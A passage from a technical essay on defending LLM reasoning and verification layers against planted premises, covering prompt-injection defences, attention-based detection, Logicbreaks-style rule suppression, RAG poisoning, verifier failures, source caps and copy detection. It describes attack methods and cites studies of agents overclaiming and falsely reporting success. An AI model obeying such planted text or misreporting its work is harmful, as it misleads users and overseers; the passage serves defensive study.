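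In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe a training method that resists injected instructions much better than SecAlign's successor, Meta-SecAlign. They report that Meta-SecAlign failed more than 95% of the time under the best attacks designed to adapt to it, and they attribute part of this to p₀ in the formula above. Injected text easily misleads the starting model, so training that stays close to its behavior on such text preserves some of the weakness. SecPO instead computes p₀ on the same input with the injection removed, and it trains on much stronger attacks. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks for agents, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against SecPO and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign.

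SecPO aims for a model that answers as if the injection were not there. In principle, such a model would also ignore a false criterion and use the original definition of spam. But the 8.8% counts only injected tasks that the model carried out, so it does not measure how often a false criterion would change a judgment. Damianakis and Psounis found that common agent benchmarks test only some of the ways attackers construct injections.

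The ideal is also harder to apply outside training, where nobody has labelled the injection. Chen, Peng and colleagues assume the application has already specified which inputs the model should trust. Some tasks depend on rules in retrieved documents, such as a refund policy, so the model can't ignore every rule it finds in them.

### A signal in the model's attention

One measure, the focus score, did separate inputs with false criteria from clean ones. *Attention Tracker* (2024) introduced this score, which measures how much attention certain parts of the model, called heads, give to the developer's instruction. Attention determines how much each part of the input influences the model's next word. In the public version of the software, a head that gives 0.3 of its attention to the instruction and 0.1 to the data scores 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. If added text raises the data's share to 0.3 and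 lowers the instruction's to 0.2, the score falls to 0.4. The final score is the average over the chosen heads.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, clean inputs had high scores in all three tasks. False criteria lowered the scores, though less than attacks that tried to change the task. Liu and colleagues recommend monitoring this score, which takes almost no computation but requires access to the model's internals.

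Later results make the method look less promising for agents. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested it on five small models. Its average AUROC was 0.97 on short inputs but only 0.57, barely better than guessing, on AgentDojo, where the injected text sits inside long tool outputs. In one model, over 40% of the attention heads gave the instruction a larger share of attention under attack, the opposite of the pattern the method relies on.

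A classifier that could use those heads scored 0.94 when trained on AgentDojo examples, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on other data. There were just 51 AgentDojo examples, so the figures are uncertain. Kawasaki and Lee tested injected instructions. These should be easier to detect than false criteria if the smaller drop in Liu and colleagues' tests is typical. A genuine policy update in a retrieved document might also draw attention away from the instruction and set off a false alarm.

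### Beyond two-way classification

Tasks with two labels suit this attack because a single false requirement can move an input from one label to the other. Liu and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to open-ended writing or multi-step agents. The planted text was also written for one input, which is realistic for a spammer but not for someone who plants a rule in a shared document without knowing which cases it will affect. The test with random criteria is closer to the second case, although it still included reasoning about the specific input. None of the five models tested was among the strongest available.

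*Nudge the Judge* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied real applications in which program code acts directly on the judgments of a model called Jev. The researchers found 228 applications where outside text could reach the model, and changed the program's decision in 81.5% of 2,273 test cases. In a trading program, altered web content lowered Jev's confidence score for bad news from 0.70 to 0.16. Jev still labelled the news negative, but the program discarded the warning because its score was below 0.5. A consistency layer that uses a model's confidence as a weight could fail in the same way.

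These attacks included commands, claims of authority and reworded content, so 81.5% is not the rate for planted rules alone. Luo and colleagues rated nearly all the changed decisions as potentially unsafe, but 92.5% of those potentially unsafe decisions were in a broad category they call information contamination. Only five concerned access control and three concerned trading.

### Horn rules and forward chaining

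In all these tests, added text led a model to apply a rule it should have ignored. In *Logicbreaks*, first released in 2024, Xue, Khare and colleagues (2025) used a simple form of logic to analyze the opposite failure, in which added text can make a model ignore a rule it should apply.

A Horn rule has the form "if P and Q, then R". Xue and colleagues use recipes from the video game Minecraft as an example. A player with a sheep can make wool, a player with wool can make string, and a player with a log can make a stick. String and a stick together make a fishing rod. Forward chaining starts from the known facts and repeatedly applies every rule whose conditions hold, until nothing new appears:

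| Step | What the player has or can make |
|---|---|
| Start | Sheep, log |
| 1 | Sheep, log, wool, stick |
| 2 | Sheep, log, wool, stick, string |
| 3 | Sheep, log, wool, stick, string, fishing rod |

Correct inference has three properties. It is monotone, meaning it never loses a fact it already has, so forgetting the sheep would be a mistake. It is maximal, meaning it applies every rule whose conditions hold, so having wool but not making string would be a mistake. It is sound, meaning it adds nothing without a rule, so adding a brick that no rule produces would be a mistake. Xue and colleagues proved that a sequence of steps has all three properties exactly when it matches forward chaining, so every mistake breaks at least one of them.

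### Cancelling a fact or a rule

Xue and colleagues then showed how a very small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can carry out forward chaining. It represents each item as 1 if the player can have it and 0 if not. An item should get a 1 if it is already known or if any applicable rule produces it. The network approximates this "or" by adding the contributions from the known facts and the applicable rules, then turning any total of 1/3 or less into 0 and any total of 2/3 or more into 1.

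This works as long as no contribution is negative. If two recipes both produce string, the total is 2, which becomes 1. But an attacker who can add an entry with a negative value can cancel a fact or a rule. In simplified form:

| Item | Already known | From a genuine rule | From the planted entry | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String, no attack | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | available |
| String, weak attack | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | available |
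| String, rule cancelled | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | missing |
| Sheep, fact cancelled | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | missing |

If the string is missing, the fishing rod that depends on it is missing too. An attacker can also plant very large positive and negative values for all the items at once. These values override the rest of the calculation and produce whatever list the attacker wants.

The paper's trained networks had the same basic design, with one layer and one attention head, and learned from random sets of 32 rules. The attacks above failed at first because these networks scale down very large values. Repeating the planted entry let the attacks cancel facts and rules, even though an attempt counted as a success only if three steps in a row matched the intended wrong sequence. Attempts to override the whole list still failed.

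Xue and colleagues also had a program search for the most effective entries to add. With two entries, these attacks cancelled facts in at least 99% of attempts and rules in all of them, and overrode the list in 57% to 77%. Attention on the cancelled rule fell from 0.25–0.29 to 0.13–0.18. An attention head's weights add up to 1, so an added entry that attracts more attention leaves less for the genuine rules.

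The results were different when Xue and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on recipes written in English and searched for strings of text that would mislead it. They suppressed a rule in 11% to 29% of attempts and a fact in 14% to 21%, but they always made the model state one chosen false recipe. The added strings often looked like gibberish. They describe the link between their theory and large models as only correlational and warn against drawing firm conclusions about large models from it.

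### Addition in a network and in a solver

Like the small networks, a weighted solver adds up contributions, so repeating a planted item can make up for its weakness in either system. Merging copies before adding them up, as a solver requires, would probably protect the small networks too.

The numbers mean different things, however. A solver adds up nonnegative penalties, and it makes no error when planted premises outweigh a correct answer. In forward chaining, adding a rule can never remove a conclusion, so a network that loses the string has made a mistake that an ordinary program applying the rules exactly would not make. That program would still accept a planted recipe for turning a log directly into a fishing rod, because soundness requires only that some rule supports each conclusion, not that the rule is true.

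The attacks also need different material, because ordinary sentences can become premises for a solver, but the negative entries in the theory have no known equivalent in words. A solver is also easier to defend, since defenders can list its premises, remove one and calculate the new margin. A large language model has no such list of what contributed to its judgment.

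## Wrong answers that pass verification

A logical verifier checks whether a conclusion follows from stated premises. If it does, the argument is valid, but the conclusion can still be false, as in the earlier argument that coral is not an animal.

A verifier accepts or rejects an answer that a model has already given, whereas a weighted solver trades beliefs off against one another. An operator may show users only the answers that pass. A planted premise can then make a wrong answer look proven, or keep a correct answer from reaching the user.

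### Tracing each step to a premise

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier for chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. In the paper's main example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. Under a rule in a document, children qualify if they are under 21 and live with a parent.

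The system, VeriCoT, checks the reasoning one step at a time. A language model translates the step into a formula, and the solver Z3 checks it against the statements accepted so far. The step passes if the formula already follows from those statements and fails if it contradicts them. Otherwise, a language model looks for premises that would support the step, either in the question and documents or in common sense. VeriCoT discards any premises that contradict what it has already accepted, then has Z3 check whether the step now follows.

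| Step in the reasoning | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | Question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
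| Charlie qualifies | None needed | |

A step can fail because it contradicts earlier statements, because VeriCoT finds no premises that prove it (an ungrounded step), or because the logic can't express it (an untranslatable step). Suppose the second step had said Charlie is at most 15. The paper calls this a contradiction, but by the premise in the table it is only ungrounded, since a limit of 18 neither proves nor rules out a limit of 15.

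An optional extra check uses another language model to assess the premises. A common-sense premise has to be acceptable, but a premise from a document only has to be supported by that document. Feng and colleagues mention "the sky is purple" as a premise that nobody should accept. It would probably fail the check as a common-sense premise, but it should pass if someone had written it into the document.

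### How often verified answers were right

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of questions. ProofWriter consists of small, self-contained collections of facts and rules, BioASQ of biomedical questions with research abstracts, and LegalBench-SARA of questions about tax law. The pass rate is the share of answers whose reasoning passed every check, and precision is the share of those answers that were correct. The last column follows from the paper's other figures:

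| Question set | Questions | All answers correct | Pass rate | Precision | Correct among answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 400 | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 340 | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| LegalBench-SARA | 367 | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Precision was higher than overall accuracy on all three sets. Feng and colleagues call verification a strong predictor of a correct answer, but the last column supports this only for ProofWriter. On BioASQ, about 84% of the answers that passed were right, compared with about 80% of those that failed. Only about 86 answers passed, so the difference could easily be chance.

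ProofWriter probably did better because its answer key depends on the supplied rules. Any answer that follows from those rules is correct by definition. In medicine and law, an answer can follow from the documents and still be wrong, even when nobody has tampered with them.

VeriCoT's search for premises lets outside text into the proof, but VeriCoT isn't usable without that search. Without it, pass rates were only 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on LegalBench-SARA.

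When reasoning fails, VeriCoT can return the errors to the model and ask for a revision. The table shows results before and after this step, without the optional judge:

| Question set | Pass rate | Passed with a wrong answer, as a share of all questions | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% → 60.1% | 2.7% → 6.0% | 75.8% → 74.1% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% → 33.4% | 4.0% → 4.6% | 81.4% → 82.0% |
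| LegalBench-SARA | 15.2% → 25.2% | 2.0% → 3.6% | 80.0% → 81.4% |

Revision helped many more answers pass verification but hardly changed how many were correct. On ProofWriter, the share of questions with a wrong answer that passed verification more than doubled. REFLEX similarly improved consistency without improving accuracy.

Feng and colleagues also trained a smaller model on reasoning that had passed verification. Its accuracy was 79.7% on BioASQ and 51.1% on ProofWriter, compared with 78.5% and 47.3% after training on randomly chosen reasoning. If planted text had caused faulty reasoning to pass, the smaller model could have learned the mistakes.

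### A false notice in the documents

Suppose someone adds a notice to the document about benefits, falsely stating that children born before 2006 no longer qualify. The result now depends on which sentences the model happens to use:

| The model's reasoning | Answer | VeriCoT's result |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005. Children born before 2006 do not qualify, so Charlie does not qualify. | Wrong | Valid |
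| Charlie is at most 18 and lives with a parent. Children under 21 who live with a parent qualify, so Charlie qualifies. | Correct | Valid |
| Charlie was born in 2005. Children born before 2006 do not qualify. But Charlie is under 21 and lives with a parent, so Charlie qualifies. | Correct | Contradiction |

The wrong answer passes because VeriCoT looks only for premises that support each step, not for everything in the document that bears on the question. The reasoning never uses the genuine rule, so Z3 never compares that rule with the notice. The reasoning in the last row is the most thorough of the three, but it mentions both the rule and the notice, and it fails. If VeriCoT reports the contradiction and asks the model to revise, the model can remove the contradiction by accepting the notice and changing its answer.

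A model that doubts the notice may have trouble expressing that doubt. In one of the paper's tax examples, a step failed as untranslatable because it included the claim that there "might be" a jurisdictional issue. The model removed the step and the reasoning passed. A remark that the notice might not be genuine could fail the same way, and the model might drop its doubt to pass.

Feng and colleagues did not test VeriCoT with false or planted documents, but they acknowledge that it cannot guarantee its premises are correct. In one of their examples, a correct answer failed without an attacker. The model was asked whether connexin hemichannels, a kind of pore in cell membranes, can be used to deliver drugs. It correctly answered yes, partly because large drug molecules can pass through. But one abstract gave a size limit of 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass, and VeriCoT added the common-sense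 premise that these drug molecules are heavier, so Z3 found a contradiction.

The model revised its reasoning to rely on one type of channel, Cx43, and this version passed. Its premises still include the size limit, the statement that macromolecules exceed it, and the statement that macromolecules can pass through Cx43 channels, which VeriCoT classes as connexin hemichannels. Given that Cx43 channels exist, these premises imply that macromolecules do not. Z3 found no contradiction because the premises can all be true if there are no macromolecules.

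AWS's commercial service has a similar limit. According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, "valid" means that the premises and the customer's rules together prove the response correct, and AWS recommends showing such a response to the user. The check ignores passages the application marks as source material, so a planted document can't supply a premise directly. But it does take premises from the user's question and the model's response.

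Suppose a company grants parental leave after a year of full-time work. Because of a planted personnel note, the model writes that a new employee has worked full time for two years and is therefore eligible. If the service treats the two years as a premise, the answer is valid. If it treats them as a claim, the answer doesn't pass, because the rules can't prove how long the employee has worked. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. The service may find that claim valid if the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine.

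### Support from a poisoned source

Many systems use a natural language inference (NLI) model to check whether the cited passages imply the answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested such a checker on 150 questions about UK building regulations. The planted passages gave wrong values for things like the width of an escape stair. With five planted passages per question and no defense, the system gave the attacker's value and omitted the correct one on 33 questions.

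The checker stopped most of these attacks, but mainly by withholding answers. Setups with the checker refused 69% to 80% of poisoned questions, and adding it lowered accuracy on clean questions by up to 74 percentage points. In the main experiments, the checker never found that an answer contradicted its source, only that it could not confirm the answer.

Without a filter on the retrieved passages, 115 wrong answers passed the checker, and 110 of them cited a planted passage. The checker's confidence averaged 0.74 for those answers and 0.64 for correct ones. The planted passages stated the wrong value plainly, so they strongly supported the wrong answer. The checker's confidence predicted correctness fairly well among answers that passed without citing a planted passage (AUROC 0.81), but much worse than guessing across all answers that passed without filtering (AUROC 0.21).

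*Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that an NLI check alone detected none of about 15 poisoned cases in a test of 100. The full system, which also checked for suspicious wording and disagreement between documents, detected 40%. In a separate test where the attacker only swapped names or numbers, even the full system detected nothing. The samples are small, but a passage with a swapped number looks just like a genuine one and fully supports the wrong answer.

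Newer models can make the same mistake. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive, with no attacker involved. One of its search tools reported finding 20 documents from 1920, but the output omitted that 20 was the maximum it could return. The archive had 4,772. In a test of this and similar omissions, three models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged prepared false answers. They accepted them in all 90 cases when the tool's output was incomplete and in none when it was complete.

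Jeffries then varied both the question put to the verifiers and the evidence they received. The table shows how often they accepted 46 false answers that agents had actually written, with 92 judgments per cell:

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking the verifiers about correctness made no difference when they had only the tool's output. They also needed the missing facts, which Jeffries had already established. A verifier given planted text rarely has a record of established facts like this.

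In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) ranks verifiers by the source of the standard they check against. A more independent source can move a verifier to a higher level, but a more accurate judge does not.

### Reporting the opposite of the verdict

An answer can also go wrong after the solver has finished. In Huang and Deng's experiments, the solver's verdict was always correct, and the attacker only tried to change what the model told the user.

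The experiment used small generated logic formulas with 8 or 10 variables. The solver Z3 decided whether any combination of true and false values satisfied each formula, and a separate program confirmed the verdict by checking the solution or trying every combination. The model received the verdict and had to report it along with a conclusion. The attacker's text was either inside the formula or in a note beside it, and either blunt or subtle. Five open models each had 48 trials with each of these four kinds of text, 24 with an ordinary prompt and 24 with a hardened prompt that told the model to treat formulas and notes as untrusted and to rely on the verified verdict.

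The table shows how often the model's conclusion was the opposite of the correct one:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 91% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 53% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 28% | 1% |
| All five | 61% | 14% |

Without the attacker's text, only Llama made this mistake, in 4 of 240 cases. The hardened prompt helped every model, but an attacker who anticipates it can recover some of the lost success.

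How often a model was misled depended heavily on the wording. The blunt note never misled Qwen, but a subtle note that contained no command misled it 58% of the time. That rate comes from only 24 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. The subtle note was also the most effective text overall, with a success rate of 71%.

A model's resistance to one kind of pressure also did not reliably predict its resistance to another. In a separate test where the user pressed the models to contradict a verified verdict, Llama did so 62% of the time and gpt-oss never did. Yet gpt-oss was the easiest to mislead with text beside the verdict.

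None of the five models was a frontier model, and the largest had about 20 billion parameters. Huang and Deng preferred open models for their transparency and worried that frontier models' results would vary randomly, though repeated trials could have measured that variation. Larger models may well resist planted premises better, but they misreport their own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of incomplete runs ended with a misleading report.

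A stricter reporting format may help. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), six models falsely reported success after 22.8% of failed tool calls, but after only 0.8% when they had to follow a structured policy for reporting evidence. Neither study included an attacker, so it is still unknown how often a frontier model would reverse a solver's verdict.

### Taking the conclusion from the verdict

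A monitor can catch reversed conclusions, but only if it compares the right things. Suppose a company asks whether its access rules ever let a guest open the payroll file. The solver searches for a case in which they do and finds none, so the rules are safe. The model can report this correctly, or it can go wrong in two ways:

| What the model tells the user | Compare the reported verdict with the real one | Compare the conclusion with the reported verdict | Compare the conclusion with the real verdict |
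|---|---|---|---|
| No such case exists, so the rules are safe | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Such a case exists, so the rules are unsafe | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| No such case exists, but the rules are unsafe | Missed | Caught | Caught |

Comparing the verdict the model reported with the solver's actual verdict would have missed 57% of the reversals under the ordinary prompt and 53% under the hardened one. In those cases, the model quoted the solver correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion.

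Only the comparison in the last column catches every reversal by itself. To make that comparison, a program has to work out the conclusion that follows from the real verdict. It can then print that conclusion and ignore the model's version, as Huang and Deng propose.

In their proof that this works, φ is the formula, v is the solver's verdict on it, and ρ is a fixed function that turns a verdict into an answer. In the payroll example, ρ turns "no such case" into "the rules are safe". The solver supplies evidence for its verdict, called a certificate, and an independent check of that certificate guarantees that v is correct for φ. If φ faithfully represents the question, ρ(v) is the correct answer. The program prints ρ(v) whatever the model writes, so text that reaches the model during narration cannot change the answer, and the rate of reversals is zero.

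This remedy works only when a program can compute the answer from the verdict, so it suits yes-or-no questions but not requests to explain a policy. If the model also writes an explanation, the planted text could still lead it to argue for the opposite of the printed answer.

The proof also assumes that the formalization is right, and in practice it often isn't. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), a language-model judge found an unfaithful translation behind 29 of 124 wrong answers that had formally checked proofs. The remedy also fails against a planted premise, as in the swallow example. If the false notice were among the premises, the program would print that Charlie does not qualify.

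Printing the answer directly can even remove a safeguard in such a case, because a model that had read both the notice and the genuine rule might have told the user that they conflict. A program could keep some of that benefit by printing the premises with the conclusion, for example that Charlie does not qualify if, as a notice in the document states, children born before 2006 are excluded. VeriCoT already records each premise and whether it came from the context or from common sense, so this would need no further work from a model. A benefits officer might then recognize the notice as false, but Charlie probably would not.

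## Limiting which premises count and how much

It would be safer to stop the false notice about Charlie's benefit before it reached the solver. An admission check tries to do this by testing each proposed premise before the solver may use it.

### A gate in front of the solver

CPUNeSy, a system from September 2026, lets a language model propose facts and Horn rules but not add them directly. A gate first checks whether the source supports each one. A program then derives the answer from the accepted premises and can record every step.

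In one of the paper's legal examples, Chen and Zhou sign a form agreeing to conclude a service contract within thirty days. Chen then refuses without cause, and the question is whether Zhou can claim damages. The model proposes four facts: the two signed the form, they agreed to conclude a contract later, the form identifies the parties and the subject, and Chen refused. The rules come from a fixed legal text. Under these rules, the first three facts make the form a preliminary contract, Chen's refusal breaches it, and the breach entitles Zhou to claim damages.

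A second check, the barrier, stops the model from writing the conclusion into the premises. The model may propose only the kinds of fact that no rule can derive, so "Zhou may claim damages" can enter only when a rule derives it. Li, Qiu and colleagues tested the barrier by adding the target conclusion as a fact to 120 cases in which it was false, and the barrier rejected all 120. The barrier rejects such facts by design, so the test shows only that the code works.

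The barrier blocks a planted sentence that simply asserts the answer, but it doesn't stop an attacker from planting one of the underlying facts, such as Chen's refusal. The proof behind the barrier also assumes a fixed set of rules. If an outsider could add a rule that anyone who signs such a form may claim damages, the barrier would allow the conclusion because it would follow from a rule.

Li, Qiu and colleagues prove a soundness theorem for the whole system. If the source checker never accepts an unsupported premise and the logic checker never accepts an invalid step, then every stored premise has a record of its support that others can recheck, and every certified answer follows from the stored premises within a set number of steps. When an operator deletes a source, the system also removes every saved conclusion that depended on it. They prove the theorem by induction, showing that these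 properties hold at the start and that each permitted operation preserves them.

The last guarantee would be useful after someone discovered a planted page. The assumption about the source checker is the weak point, because the paper does not establish it for ordinary language, where the checker may itself be a language model. Even a perfect source checker would accept the notice excluding children born before 2006, because the notice is in the document.

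### When every attempt makes the same mistake

CPUNeSy extracts the facts twice and abstains if the two attempts lead to different answers. This catches random slips but not an error that both attempts share.

Let β be the share of questions on which the attempts tend toward the same wrong answer, each giving it with a probability of at least 1 − σ. On all other questions, each attempt gives the right answer with a probability of at least 1/2 + δ. If the attempts are otherwise independent and the system needs a majority among k of them, its rate of wrong answers lies between

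β(1 − e^(−2k(1/2 − σ)²)) and β + e^(−2kδ²)

Suppose β is 10%, σ is 0.1 and δ is 0.3:

| Attempts | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7% | 79.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26.5% |
| 50 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The formula provides very little information with two attempts. With fifty, it gives an error rate of 10%, which no number of further attempts can lower. A planted sentence produces this kind of error for the same reason that it survives LINC's voting.

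Shared errors also mattered without an attacker. On 240 legal questions, CPUNeSy answered 97.1% correctly with the model K3, compared with 87.9% for the better of two ordinary prompting methods. With DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B, whose attempts more often shared an error, it scored 7.9 points lower than ordinary prompting. Abstentions count as mistakes in these figures.

### Rechecking the source

Li, Qiu and colleagues measured how much a source check helped on ContractNLI, a set of questions about whether a contract supports or contradicts a statement. They kept the facts from both attempts unchanged and had a language model recheck whether the contract supported the facts behind each answer.

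| Model | Check | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Agreement only | 1,533 | 252 | 306 |
| DeepSeek | Agreement and source recheck | 1,482 | 189 | 420 |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | Agreement only | 858 | 128 | 51 |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | Agreement and source recheck | 844 | 120 | 73 |

For DeepSeek, the recheck removed 63 wrong answers, a quarter of those that remained. It also withheld 51 correct answers, and the share of questions answered fell from 85.4% to 79.9%. The recheck is worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than 1.81 times as bad as a withheld answer. For Seed, the recheck removed only 8 of 128 wrong answers, and a wrong answer would have to be more than 2.75 times as bad as a withheld answer for it to be worthwhile.

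These contracts contained no planted premises, so the recheck was catching the models' own misreadings. A planted clause should pass the same test. Certified answers were also no more accurate. Of DeepSeek's certified answers, 12.0% were wrong, compared with 11.3% of all its answers after the recheck. The paper describes certification as a way to control which answers users see and attributes most of the gain in accuracy to the solver.

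### Capping what one source can add

A source cap accepts that some false premises will get through and limits the damage. In the whale example, three planted pairs at 0.4 each overturn a correct answer with a weight of 0.9. Suppose the premises from one source can add at most 0.5:

| Planted pairs | Cap per source | Penalty added | "A whale is a mammal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three from one source | none | 1.2 | rejected |
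| Three from one source | 0.5 | 0.5 | kept |
| One from each of three sources | 0.5 | 1.2 | rejected |
| One from each of three sources | 0.25 | 0.75 | kept |
| One from each of four sources | 0.25 | 1.0 | rejected |

A designer can build this cap from ordinary soft clauses. Each source gets an extra statement, "this source is reliable", with a weight equal to the cap. The fact about fins then becomes "this source is not reliable, or whales have fins", with its usual weight. The solver can reject the whole source for a fixed penalty, so the source can't add more than that penalty, no matter how many premises it supplies or how they connect.

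This is a milder form of the all-or-nothing treatment that protected merging against liars in Everaere and colleagues' work. It shares that treatment's drawback, which is that rejecting a source also discards its true statements. A cap also limits honest sources, so under either cap in the table, a single reliable document could not correct a false belief weighted at 0.9.

The cap works in memory only if each stored conclusion keeps the label of the source it came from. In the aquarium example, the planted comment led to two false memories, each with a weight of 0.5. If both are labeled as coming from the comment, a cap of 0.5 limits their total to 0.5, and the assistant keeps its belief that coral is an animal. If the system labels the second memory as the assistant's own work, the total is 1.0 and the assistant drops that belief.

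*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes defending agent memory with caps based on where a claim came from. Its experiments also show why confident wording, which an attacker can easily adopt, is a poor substitute for knowing the source. In 60 scenarios where facts changed over time and people stated them with varying confidence, weighting statements by confidence generally helped, but every method that did so failed when the true statement was hedged and the false one was firm.

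The designer must also decide what counts as one source. A cap on each website makes a stranger's comment count toward the same limit as the article above it, while a cap on each account gives someone with ten accounts ten times the limit.

### The price of another source

Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. According to *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015), Douceur introduced the term in 2002, taking it from a book about a woman with sixteen personalities.

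False identities are often cheap. Many platforms text a code to confirm a new account, and vendors sell access to phone numbers that can receive it. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices per verification of $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan for the year to July 2025. With a cap of 0.25, the attacker in the whale example needs four sources, and four verifications would cost about 40 cents in the UK and $20 in Japan. Some purchases fail, though. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

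These prices are for accounts that can post comments or reviews. They are a poor guide to the cost of getting a false claim into a medical journal or a company's policy folder, where a cap would offer much more protection.

Some systems make false identities harder to hide by examining their connections. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) links devices by physical proximity. To keep 3,000 fake devices reasonably well hidden, an attacker would need 60,000 links to genuine users, spread over 500 devices that are costly to run.

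Such methods fail if the false identities don't behave as expected. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) found that more than 70% of fake accounts on the Chinese social network Renren had no links to other fakes, although existing detectors looked for tightly connected groups. Planted web pages don't need to link to one another either.

### Detecting copied sources

Sources can look separate even though one copied from another. Researchers in truth discovery, the study of how to find the true value when sources conflict, have tried to detect such copying from the content alone. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives an example with five databases that list the employers of five researchers. The first is entirely correct. The third has three mistakes, and the fourth and fifth copied from it. A simple vote gets three of the five employers wrong because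 the third database's mistakes are counted three times.

Their method relies on the fact that shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared truths. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and every question has five possible wrong answers:

| | Independent sources | One copies 80% of its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the same true answer | 64.0% | 76.8% |
| Both give the same false answer | 0.8% | 16.2% |

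Two sources are only 1.2 times as likely to share a true answer if one copied the other, but about 20 times as likely to share a false one. The method combines this evidence across all the questions the sources have in common, then counts only the part of each source's vote that is probably independent.

In the whale example, suppose the system is certain that three sources copy from one another at this rate. The first source gets a weight of 1, the second 0.2 and the third 0.04. Their three pairs then add 0.496 instead of 1.2, and the system keeps the correct answer.

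Dong and colleagues tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookstores and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote was right for 71% of the books, and allowing for copying raised this to 83%. The figure rose to 89% when the method also weighted each store by its estimated accuracy and treated similar lists as partial agreement. Popularity was a poor guide, since a vote among only the ten most-copied stores was right for 58% of the books.

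This evidence is harder to get for planted premises. Two planted pages may share only one claim, whereas the bookstores had long catalogs to compare. The system also has to recognize that the shared claim is false, and it estimates this partly from the votes. Dong and colleagues warn that if a source has many copies, its values can win the first round of voting, and the copies then seem to share only true values. Their method therefore allows for copying from the start.

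An attacker can also fill a page with accurate material and change one sentence. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) suggests looking for sources whose accuracy on material they share with others differs sharply from their accuracy on the rest, but one false sentence would hardly change the average accuracy.

### Protecting established beliefs

A designer can make the correct answer harder to overturn instead of limiting the planted premises. In belief-revision theory, "entrenchment" means how hard a belief is to give up. *ZX-Calculus* (2026) defines it as a ranking of all statements, with logical truths at the top. When beliefs conflict, the reasoner gives up the lowest-ranked one first.

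Planted evidence has a different effect under a ranking than under a sum of weights. Each planted pair about whales creates a conflict between the answer (0.9), the fact (0.8) and the rule (0.4). If the system always drops the lowest-ranked of the three, it drops the rule every time, and a hundred pairs have no more effect than one. To overturn the answer, the attacker would need a fact and a rule that both rank above it. For the same reason, the system ignores legitimate evidence that is weak in each part but strong in total, such as many small studies with the same result.

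AGM theory always accepts the new statement, so entrenchment determines only which older beliefs to give up. To protect against planted text, a consistency-checking layer has to rank new statements along with the old ones.

A MaxSAT solver can approximate a ranking if important beliefs get very large weights. With a weight of 10, the whale answer would survive 25 planted pairs at 0.4 each, if the solver settles ties in its favor, but not 26. Only a hard clause would survive any number. The following table compares this protection with its cost, assuming that an honest correction from one source has a weight of 1.0:

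| Weight of the existing belief | Planted pairs needed to overturn it | Honest corrections needed to overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 12 | 5 |
| Hard clause | impossible | impossible |

A larger weight makes planted and honest evidence less effective by about the same factor, because the solver processes both the same way. In 2006, for instance, astronomers changed the definition of a planet, and Pluto no longer qualified. A layer with "Pluto is a planet" as a hard clause would have rejected the new definition and any correct answer that depended on it.

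Hard clauses therefore suit statements for which any change would be a mistake, such as those of arithmetic. For other beliefs, *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) offers a more flexible standard. A core belief deserves protection because many others depend on it. It should withstand pressure or general skepticism when nobody offers evidence about the belief itself, but it need not survive every challenge. This standard would help against a user who merely insists that whales are fish, but less against planted premises, which look like the specific evidence that ought to change a belief.

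### Abstaining when the result is close

A layer can also decline to answer when the penalties for keeping and rejecting an answer are nearly equal. Here it abstains if they differ by less than 0.5:

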